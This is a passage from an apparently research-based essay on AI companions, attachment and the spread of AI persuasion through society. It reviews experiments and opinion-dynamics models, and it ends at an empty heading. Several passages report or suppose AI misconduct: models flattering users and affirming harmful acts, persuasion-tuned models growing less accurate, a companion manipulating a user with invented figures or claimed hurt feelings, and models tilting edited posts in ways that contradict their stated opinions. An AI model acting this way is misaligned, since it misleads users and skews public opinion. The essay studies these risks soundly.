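Neither trial can show how years of memory would affect a relationship. By the fifth day, the DeepMind chatbot could remember only four earlier conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on AI companions, cites earlier research in which remembered details increased familiarity and disclosure, while wrong or insensitive recall damaged trust. Memory may matter little at the start of a relationship and much more once the user and the AI have a shared history that could be lost.

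### What people bring to a new AI

Attachment also depends on the user's earlier experience. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They then asked 110 of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no name and no personality beyond a short instruction to be a companion.

People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new chatbot. In the first week, many of their ratings of the two were close. The gap widened in the second week, then began to narrow in the third. By the fourth week, their ratings of attachment to the two no longer differed significantly.

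Some of this convergence may come from people dropping out, since only 84 participants remained at the end and those who disliked the chatbot had more reason to leave. The ratings also did not converge completely. Participants still rated their relationship with their own companion as more intense, on a scale that included whether the companion was irreplaceable, and expected to be more troubled if they had to stop using it. The study suggests that experienced users can quickly become comfortable with a new AI but still attach some value to a particular companion.

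The best predictors of attachment and dependence in the survey were how far users believed the AI could think and act, how much it felt like a friend, and how actively they engaged with it. Hwang and colleagues propose that beliefs about the AI lead to a sense of friendship, then engagement, then attachment. But the survey measured everything at one time, so attachment may equally lead people to see more of a mind in the AI.

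### Three hard cases

Suppose a programmer uses an AI assistant every day to write code. She once mentioned her divorce when she needed to move a deadline, and months later the assistant asks how she is coping. She does not have a relationship with it, no matter how often she uses it or how much it stores about her, because she relies on it for code and would switch to a better tool without regret. The assistant may still be able to use the information about her divorce to influence her, since that does not require her to be attached to it.

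Someone who uses an AI assistant for practical tasks could come to have a relationship with it if she began opening it at night to talk about her divorce. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of practical use, while in 6.5% the user had sought a companion. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems were the partner in 36.7% of posts, far more than Replika or Character.AI, though users of those products have their own communities. An AI model sorted the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

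A man who role-plays with twenty characters is harder to classify. He may be doing what readers of novels do. Weber-Guskar discusses "imaginative perception", in which someone responds to a character as if it had feelings without believing that it does. She also sees a problem with the comparison, because Anna Karenina does the same thing whatever the reader wants, while an AI character answers back and can become part of daily life.

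A man who talks to twenty AI characters, drops each one when its story ends and never discusses his own affairs is using interactive fiction and has no relationship with any of them. If he confides in one and would miss it, he has a relationship with that one. Even if he were attached to all twenty, they would add only one person to the provider's reach, so counting personas would exaggerate the concentration of influence.

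The last case is a user who says "it is only software" but grieves when an update changes it. One member of the Reddit community wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him", and compared losing him to the death of a good friend. Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants also did not believe that AI was truly conscious, including many who were sad to stop talking to it. Such a user has a relationship with the AI if they also confide in it and rely on it. Grief alone would not be enough, because people can grieve for a cancelled television series. Knowing that the AI is software might make the user more sceptical of its opinions, but they can still be attached to it.

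Most people who use an AI system do not meet the definition, but the premise holds if even a small share do. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users met it, a single provider would have 12 million such relationships. The actual share is uncertain because the British and American surveys measured use, reliance and attachment separately.

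## How far conversation with AI changes beliefs and choices

The third premise is that relationships with AI systems change what people believe and do. Without such changes, even twelve million relationships would give a provider little influence. Experiments on tens of thousands of people show that a conversation with an AI system can change beliefs and behavior. But most participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot, often for less than ten minutes, so the evidence that relationships have this effect is much weaker.

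### What counts as influence

The influence of a conversation on someone is the difference between what they believe or do after it and what they would have believed or done without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Researchers therefore assign people at random to have the conversation or not, and compare the two groups:

influence = average outcome with the conversation − average outcome without it

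The measured effect of a conversation with an AI depends on what the comparison group does instead. Its members might do nothing, read a leaflet, talk to a friend, or chat to the same AI about an unrelated topic. If an AI companion persuades a man to see a doctor, but his wife would have persuaded him the next day, the AI has only made him go sooner.

Suppose a man tells his AI companion that his brother wants to borrow money. The companion could influence him through argument, by giving reasons why family loans go badly, or through advice, by suggesting he lend half the sum with a written agreement. It could also influence him through its choice of subject, by asking about the loan every evening and never about the year his brother let him stay rent-free, or through approval, by telling him he is right to be annoyed. Most experiments test argument, which is the easiest to measure because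 researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after the conversation.

Any of these can become manipulation, which is commonly understood as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. The AI companion would be manipulating the man if it invented a figure for unpaid family loans, or told him it would be hurt if he ignored its advice. Attachment alone doesn't make influence manipulative, since people reasonably give weight to the views of those who know them well. One useful test is whether he would still be influenced if he learned how the influence worked and who wanted it. An argument from true facts would usually still persuade him, but praise would probably lose its effect once he learned that the AI gives it to everyone.

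Some definitions also require an intention to manipulate. These are hard to apply to AI, because a model may pick up a habit of flattery in training without anyone intending it. The user is misled either way, but without intent it is harder to say who is responsible.

### Opinions and votes

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on argument. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and instructed each model to move the participant towards a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after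 two turns and still be paid.

The most persuasive standard model that Hackenburg and colleagues highlight, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points, while an August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. They attribute the gap to post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model responds. The 3.2-point gap is about twice the 1.6-point gain they would expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power.

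A model told to focus on facts and evidence was 2.3 points more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the participant made it just 0.4 points more persuasive.

A provider controls both the post-training and the instructions, so it could make its system more persuasive without knowing much about its users. Other groups can also use these methods to build a persuasive chatbot, though they lack a large provider's audience. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive.

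Researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from conversations with AI models, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model can therefore appear to reason from evidence while misleading the user. This would be manipulation if someone had trained the model to persuade regardless of the truth.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasion during the 2024 presidential election in the United States, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and the campaign over a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the three elections, participants talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects were larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI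 Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that after about six minutes with a pro-Harris AI, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris in how they rated the candidates. This doesn't mean that 3.9% of them switched their vote.

Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have put them on their guard and made the effects smaller. But they had also agreed to listen, which most voters would not do.

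Much of the effect fades, but some of it can last for months. In a follow-up to one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after a single conversation. In its first two experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, while that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

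### From opinions to actions

People can change their minds about nuclear weapons without acting on their new views. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

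A conversation with AI of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave an average of 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. In a separate test of donations, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

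The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment or the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

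Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. AI companions often learn what their users care about, so a system whose goal was to get users to act could prompt those who already agreed, without needing to convert anyone.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

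The figure doesn't measure influence. In the control group, where GPT-4o gave suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. The 16-point difference shows that people were more likely to report following advice about a personal problem than about a hobby, but not how many did something they would not otherwise have done. Someone already planning to see a physiotherapist would count as having followed advice to see one. The answers were also self-reported, and people may have wanted to seem cooperative.

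People in the study followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow it. But following advice about a personal problem brought no more lasting benefit to well-being than following advice about a hobby.

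### Approval and choice of subject

An AI system that agrees with its user can influence them by making them more certain of an opinion they already hold. In a study published in Science, Stanford computer scientists examined how models respond to people's disputes with others (Stanford, 2026). The models often affirmed what users had done, even when it was harmful or illegal. Users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, yet they still preferred the agreeable AI.

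Users' preference for flattery gives providers a commercial reason to keep it. It also makes flattery hard for users to detect, since a conversation that confirms their view feels like a good one. Flattery may also make advice more persuasive. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the AI's advice after conversations in which it had flattered them more. That analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so people already inclined to follow the advice may have drawn more praise from the AI.

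Much less research has examined how the topics an AI system raises influence people. The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers indirect evidence because it randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British policy. At the end of the month, the personal group was 7.5 points more interested in AI companionship than the policy group and 5.4 points more inclined to see AI as conscious. Their emotional health was also worse, but by only 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference.

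The subject of conversation alone produced these differences, without any attempt to persuade. A provider also influences the subject when it decides whether its AI opens by asking about the user's feelings or about the news. However, Kirk and colleagues imposed the subject for a month, whereas a user can usually change it. Their trial also doesn't show whether an AI could make people care more about a particular political issue by mentioning it often.

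### Tailoring, dialogue and warmth

If AI relationships are especially persuasive, it is probably because the system has information about the user, responds to what they say and has a warm manner. Experiments have tested each of these features separately, and the results mostly suggest that they matter little.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of using AI to persuade people in two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, with a total of 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 wrote some participants a single general argument against their view, and wrote others one tailored to their traits and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn debate with GPT-4. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

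The approaches typically moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor dialogue clearly beat the single general argument. The motivational interview, which Argyle and colleagues had expected to work best, was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so any undetected advantage was probably small.

This seems to conflict with the Science experiments, in which a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. The amount of information may explain the difference. Argyle and colleagues found that the core arguments were much the same across their approaches, but a nine-minute conversation with a model that answers objections can contain many more claims than a 200-word message.

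Research on conspiracy theories supports this explanation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, they varied one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained about as effective when they told participants that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the dialogue with one tailored message. The effect fell substantially only when they told the AI not to use facts or reasoning. In their own explanations, participants also credited the arguments more than rapport.

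This result is reassuring about manipulation, because the AI did not need to hide its purpose or win people's affection. But conspiracy theories are unusually open to factual correction. Better information would not settle a personal question such as whether to leave a marriage, and an AI companion's manner might matter more there.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that warmth did not help an AI assistant persuade people. The researchers told 407 participants about a fictional city, Harborview, where experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. The assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone but varying its manner. The warm version praised participants' questions and used emojis, and the tailored version related its points to their work or hobbies.

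The plain assistant was the most persuasive, measured by changes in participants' confidence in the experts. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive. An assistant with both was more persuasive than the separate effects would suggest, but no more persuasive than the plain one. In every group, most participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed how many did so. Every participant talked to an assistant that encouraged them to reconsider, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without one.

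Emojis and "Great question" are a superficial form of warmth, and strangers may find them insincere. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for a year may respond differently to its kindness. The experiment still shows that a friendly style does not necessarily make an AI more persuasive.

The evidence on tailoring is more extensive, and the gains are small where they appear at all:

| Study | What the AI knew about the person | Result compared with no tailoring |
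|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political opinions | Initial opinion and reasons; in some versions, demographics and politics | 0.4 points more persuasive, on top of 8.5 |
| Argyle and colleagues | Personal traits and beliefs | No clear difference |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Demographics, questionnaire answers and details of the problem | 77.7% said they followed advice, against 73.6% |
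| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, and hobbies | Less persuasive with a neutral tone |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A questionnaire profile, or summaries of earlier conversations | People less inclined to take advice on the first day |

Participants in the memory group were already less receptive to advice than the control group on the first day, when their chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have been responsible. People may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot they had just met to act as if it knew them. Receptiveness to advice then rose over the five days in every group, and the group with the questionnaire profile caught up with the control group.

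Luettgau and colleagues say their estimate of personalisation's effect may be a lower bound, since real assistants can draw on hundreds of conversations. That is plausible, because knowing someone's age and job is very different from knowing that they always back down when their sister cries. Only the memory group in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues talked to an AI that could learn that kind of personal detail, from summaries of at most four earlier conversations about their relationships. Their receptiveness to its advice did not rise detectably faster than the control group's. The other trials relied on answers people gave beforehand, so they are mainly evidence against the idea that a profile built from such answers makes an AI much more persuasive.

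### Paid participants and voluntary users

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay or course credit. A political campaign with a persuasive chatbot would first have to get voters to talk to it. If one voter in 50 agreed, and the conversation moved each of them by ten points, the average across all voters would be:

0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points

People may also resent political outreach by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge a planned conversation with a political campaign. The conversation was described as meant either to inform or to persuade, and as being with either a person or an AI chatbot. People found persuasion less acceptable than information and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also judged AI outreach more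 harshly than human outreach, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in their petition experiments that all eight strategies worked and that the choice among them mattered fairly little. They similarly suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting them to engage with the AI at all.

AI companions and assistants largely avoid this obstacle because users open them voluntarily, without an invitation from the provider, and often tell them what is on their minds. A political remark in the middle of an ordinary conversation may not look like outreach, so it might not provoke the resistance that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found. An AI relationship could therefore increase influence by creating more opportunities for persuasion, even if each conversation were no more persuasive than one with a stranger.

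An AI companion's influence has limits, because someone who wants comfort after work may be irritated by an argument about tax and may leave if it keeps happening. The experiments also instructed the AI to pursue a single goal throughout the conversation. A companion that did this every evening would be unpleasant to talk to, and one that mentioned politics only occasionally would have less effect each time.

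### What a relationship could add

The most obvious way a relationship might make each conversation more persuasive is by building trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how trust changes over five short conversations. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. The AI's answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

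When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Trust tended to be high from the start rather than building gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

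This suggests that a longer relationship might add little trust, because people already trust an unfamiliar AI a good deal, but it might keep that trust from falling. The man who refuses his brother a loan never finds out how the loan would have turned out, so he gets little of the feedback that protected Jones and colleagues' participants. However, the participants' five conversations took place within a single study and created nothing like an attachment.

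Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing how a relationship with an AI affects belief. After a month of contact, participants with warmer models scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on the belief that AI is truly conscious than participants with colder models. In their separate trial of a single session, the difference a month later was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The month of contact therefore seems to have changed this belief, while the single session did not.

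But the belief was about AI itself, and the warmer models claimed to have feelings and experiences. Hearing these claims repeatedly may have been enough to persuade participants, even without attachment. Both groups talked to an AI for a month, so the comparison is between a warm relationship and a cold one. Half the participants spent that month discussing British policy, but the reported results do not cover changes in their political opinions.

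Other long trials have had different aims. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks to study their well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano) examined how companion chatbots affect people's social lives. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations collected over time, but repeated persuasion is not the same as a relationship.

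No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a long relationship with an AI system and then measured whether it changed their views on politics, money or anything else outside the relationship. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically, because researchers would have to encourage attachment and then try to exploit it. The claim that intimacy makes AI more persuasive is therefore supported only by correlations, such as the link between closeness and donations in *The Bots of Persuasion*, and by analogy with human relationships.

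Even without any effect of intimacy, repetition could make a considerable difference. Suppose one conversation moves someone's opinion by ten points and 40% of the change remains a month later, roughly as in the Science experiments. If the AI returned to the subject every month with the same effect, the total change just after each conversation, S, would level off where

S = 10 + 0.4S, so S ≈ 16.7 points

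Just before each conversation, the effect would have fallen back to about 6.7 points. If the effect of a single conversation kept fading at that rate, almost none of it would remain by the end of a year. In reality, later conversations would probably have less effect, because users would hear the same arguments again or would already have moved as far as they were willing to. They might also tire of the subject or the AI.

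## When millions of private conversations shift opinion together

The fourth premise is that the changes an AI system makes to individual opinions run in a common direction, or that someone can make them do so. Otherwise, the changes could cancel out and leave public opinion where it was. Some evidence supports this premise. Ordinary assistants shift groups of people in the same direction on some policy questions, by modest amounts, and models from different companies seem to have similar effects. But this evidence comes from single conversations with an unfamiliar assistant, so it is a weak guide to the effects of AI companions.

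### Why correlation matters more than the size of each shift

Suppose 100 million people talk to the same AI system, and each person's opinion on some question shifts up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100. If the shifts are independent of one another, they cancel almost completely. The typical movement in the average is

5 / √100,000,000 = 0.0005 points

Now suppose that the shifts are slightly correlated, because every conversation comes from a model with the same faint tilt. If r is the correlation between any two users' shifts and N is the number of users, the typical movement becomes

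5 × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.01 between people's shifts, this is about 0.5 points, a thousand times as much. Nobody could detect it by reading a few conversations, because the shared tilt accounts for 1% of the variation in people's shifts.

| Correlation between users' shifts | Typical movement in the average, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
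| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 5 |

The size of each shift matters much less than whether the shifts are correlated. If every independent shift doubled to 10 points, the average would still move by only 0.001 points. Once the shifts are correlated, a larger audience does not help them cancel. At a correlation of 0.01, the average moves about as much with 100 million users as it would with 100 independent people.

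Half a point is still small, and would matter mainly on questions that divide a country almost evenly. The direction of the shift is also random in this calculation, since the model's tilt need not be deliberate. If a provider deliberately moved everyone by half a point, the effect would be the same size but in the direction the provider wanted.

Competition between providers helps only if their models differ. If four equally large providers had models with unrelated tilts, the typical movement in the average would fall from 0.5 points to 0.25, but it would stay at 0.5 if all four leaned the same way.

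### How a shared source spreads from person to person

Users of an AI system also talk to each other, and to people who don't use it. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of how opinions spread. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of those they listen to, which may include their own. If everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through other people, and opinions don't cycle forever, the group settles on one opinion. That consensus is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. Each person's weight measures their influence, which is greater when influential people listen to them.

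Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when such a society would arrive at the truth. They assumed that everyone starts with an independent and somewhat inaccurate estimate, so individual errors cancel out in a large society unless one person's error keeps a noticeable weight. They proved that a growing society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

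In a hypothetical town, everyone has ten friends and also talks to the same doctor. If ties run both ways and everyone, including the doctor, weighs their contacts equally, each person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. The doctor then has one-twelfth of all the influence, whether the town has a thousand inhabitants or a million, so her mistakes don't average out as the town grows.

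An AI system that everyone consults fails the condition in the same way, with consequences that depend on its accuracy. A model trained on a vast amount of text may answer questions about vaccines more accurately than almost any of its users could, in which case society would become better informed but would also adopt the model's errors. On questions of taste or value, which have no correct answer, society would adopt the model's leaning.

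A shared source may matter most on new subjects. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to cases where most people begin with no opinion. In the worst case, the consensus reflects the starting information of a single person, a "belief dictatorship". If people asked an AI system about a new medical treatment before hearing about it from anyone else, the AI could have a similar influence.

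DeGroot's people can drift any distance from where they began, which is not very realistic. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen let people keep some attachment to their starting view. Their model can also include a source that never changes its mind, which *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) calls a "fully stubborn" agent. An AI system with a fixed position on some question is such a source. Suppose that everyone forms their opinion as follows:

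new opinion = 0.20 × own starting view + 0.75 × peers' average + 0.05 × AI's view

Once the average opinion x has stopped moving, it must satisfy the same equation. If s is the average starting view and a is the AI's view, then

x = 0.20s + 0.75x + 0.05a, so x = 0.8s + 0.2a

If people are listened to about equally, the population ends up 20% of the way to the AI's view, although each person gives the AI only 5% of the weight. When the public starts at an average of 40 points and the AI stays at 60, the average rises by one point in the first round, about three after five rounds and four in the end. Most of that movement reaches people through peers whose views have already shifted.

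If people stop giving 20% weight to their own starting view and give it to their peers instead, the gap between the public and the AI shrinks by 5% every round. Half of it has closed after about 14 rounds, and in the end everyone holds the AI's view. A smaller weight on the AI would only slow this down. The outcome depends heavily on how firmly people hold their starting views, but nobody has measured these weights for real users, and a round does not correspond to a fixed length of time.

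The same arithmetic shows how people who don't use the AI could be affected. Suppose one person in ten uses it, with the weights above, while everyone else gives 80% weight to their peers and 20% to their own starting view. If everyone mixes evenly, users end up about 7% of the way to the AI's view and non-users about 2%. Because there are nine times as many non-users, most of the total change in opinion happens among people who never talk to the AI. This is one way AI companions could influence people through their friends, as Knox and colleagues suggested they would.

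*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same contrast among simulated people whose messages passed through language models. Each model distorted opinions slightly. Populations that only averaged one another's views compounded the distortion into a confident but wrong consensus, while populations anchored to their starting views largely absorbed it. The distortion varied by model, with GPT models exaggerating opinions in both directions and Llama models shifting them all downwards.

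### When the AI learns from the people it influences

Real AI systems do not hold one position for ever, since companies retrain them on newer text, some of which earlier versions helped to write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add this feedback to DeGroot's model. Their AI is an aggregator, which collects people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them:

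a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × m(t)

Here a is the AI's output, m is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and ρ is between 0 and 1. A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. The weights in m represent how much each group contributes to the training data. Acemoglu and colleagues then measure how far the eventual consensus lies from the plain average of everyone's original information.

Acemoglu and colleagues study a society with a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves. Even without AI, the majority's information counts for too much in the consensus. A designer might correct this by choosing the AI's training weights well, but would not know exactly how segregated the society was or how much each group relied on the AI. They proved that some choices of weights improve learning across the whole range of societies they consider if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically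 none do if it updates faster than a certain threshold. A fast AI copies beliefs that the social network and its own earlier output have already distorted, then returns them to the population.

The choice of training weights can also do harm at any speed. When both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight makes learning worse than having no AI, and the damage grows with segregation. Favouring the minority isn't a reliable remedy. When people rely little on the AI, favouring the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm when the groups are well mixed or highly segregated.

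Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones. Each group has first-hand information about one topic, and each local aggregator trains only on the informed group's beliefs about its topic. Local aggregators improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. This choice of training data and the requirement that the global aggregator use the same training weights for every topic partly explain the result. A large language model might instead learn to give more weight to farmers on soil and to nurses on hospitals.

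Unlike the fixed source in the earlier example, this aggregator only combines people's existing views. The eventual consensus is always a weighted average of their original beliefs, so the aggregator can exaggerate the majority's opinion but cannot lead the public to a position outside the range of those beliefs. A fixed source can pull everyone towards whatever position its owner chose. Real systems partly resemble both, because they learn from public text and then receive further training and instructions from the company. The aggregator is an example of influence concentrated in one system without anyone directing it.

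It is unclear which side of the speed threshold today's systems are on, because the model's rounds do not correspond to months, and feedback in real systems has to wait for the next round of training. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which errors from AI spread between people and return to the AI through retraining. Whether the errors fade or grow depends on a single amplification factor. It rises when people and platforms magnify what they pass on, and falls when people check it. If the factor is above one, even small initial errors grow. The equations are approximations that hold when errors are small, so they are better at showing when errors start to spread than how far they would go.

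### Evidence of a common direction

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the best test of whether ordinary assistants shift people's opinions together. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked for about ten minutes to one of six models, each from a different company. Most participants discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting, while a control group discussed travel. Although nobody told the models to persuade, 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

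Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion on each of 65 proposals with the results of earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens had read balanced briefings, questioned experts and debated in small groups. Where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, conversations with AI tended to raise it too. The pattern was absent in the control group, but it held within groups of people who belonged to the same party or started from similar opinions, so the models were not just reinforcing what each person already thought.

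People who learn the same relevant facts will often shift their opinions in the same direction, whether they learn them from an expert panel or from ChatGPT, so a shared shift is not always a sign of bias. However, the agreement with deliberative polls was only partial, and a model could match the polls on most questions while differing from them on a few that mattered to its provider.

The six models also had similar effects, and Hewitt and colleagues found no differences between them that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But with 12 topics and six models, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. If the effects really are similar, a user who switches from one company's assistant to another's will still be subject to the same shift in opinion.

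A model can also tilt the opinions people express to each other when it edits their writing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from five families human-written posts on contested topics and asked them to improve the posts without changing their meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewrite, and kept only rewrites that stayed on the same side. Models from different families tilted the posts in largely similar ways, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Google's Gemma model tilted posts in favour of every topic except atheism. Since the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, some of this tilt may reflect a general tendency towards approving language rather than a political leaning.

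The models' stated opinions did not reliably predict how they edited posts. When asked directly, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism, but their edits tilted posts against it. A bias check that only asked for their opinions would have missed this.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then worked out what would happen if everyone used such a tool. They describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with a constant opinion. In the simplest version of their model, the eventual shift in average opinion is the one-off tilt multiplied by

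(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

where λ is the weight people keep on their starting view and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit. The example with weights of 20%, 75% and 5% is a case of this formula. If λ is 0.2 and each edit moves a post 6.25% of the way to the AI's view, the multiplier is 3.2 and the public again ends up 20% of the way there.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% always used Gemma to edit their posts, opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. The shift was largest when people held loosely to their starting views and the AI favoured a side that was only slightly in the minority. The network and the tilts were real, but the simulations assumed a rule for how people change their minds, so the 8.9 figure is a possible outcome rather than a forecast.

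Research on homogenised text gives another reason to expect opinion to shift in a common direction. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models open-ended questions 50 times each. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews research in which people who write with AI also come to write more alike, even when they use models from different companies.

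Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original work had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Much of the similarity it measured arose because any two answers to the same question have something in common, although some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They do not settle how alike the models are.

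Similar wording matters less for opinion than similar content, since two assistants could both compare time to a river and still disagree about taxes. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) examines content by measuring which subjects appear more or less often after a company has trained a model to be a useful assistant. The researchers asked models for solutions to climate change and sorted the answers into 48 topics. If most assistants stopped mentioning some solutions, millions of users could come to overlook the same options without hearing an argument against them. The paper compares this with the way newspapers influence which issues voters think about. It also found that a model trained specifically on climate questions preserved a wider range of solutions.

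When an AI gives many people the same answer, the effect would be greatest on those who rely on it to form their beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading and set three conditions for it. The person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the AI told them, acts on it, and keeps holding it. Asking an AI to store a phone number would not count, because the number does not commit the user to anything.

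Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an AI where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket, and the newcomer shops there for months and comes to identify with its customers, though a cheaper shop would have suited them better. One such case has no wider effect, but if the same assistant sent every newcomer to Waitrose, it would change the town's shopping habits, and perhaps who met whom. The researchers warn that updates to a few popular models could shift beliefs in one direction across a society. Their paper defines this process but does not measure how often it happens.

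### The objection that flattery cancels out

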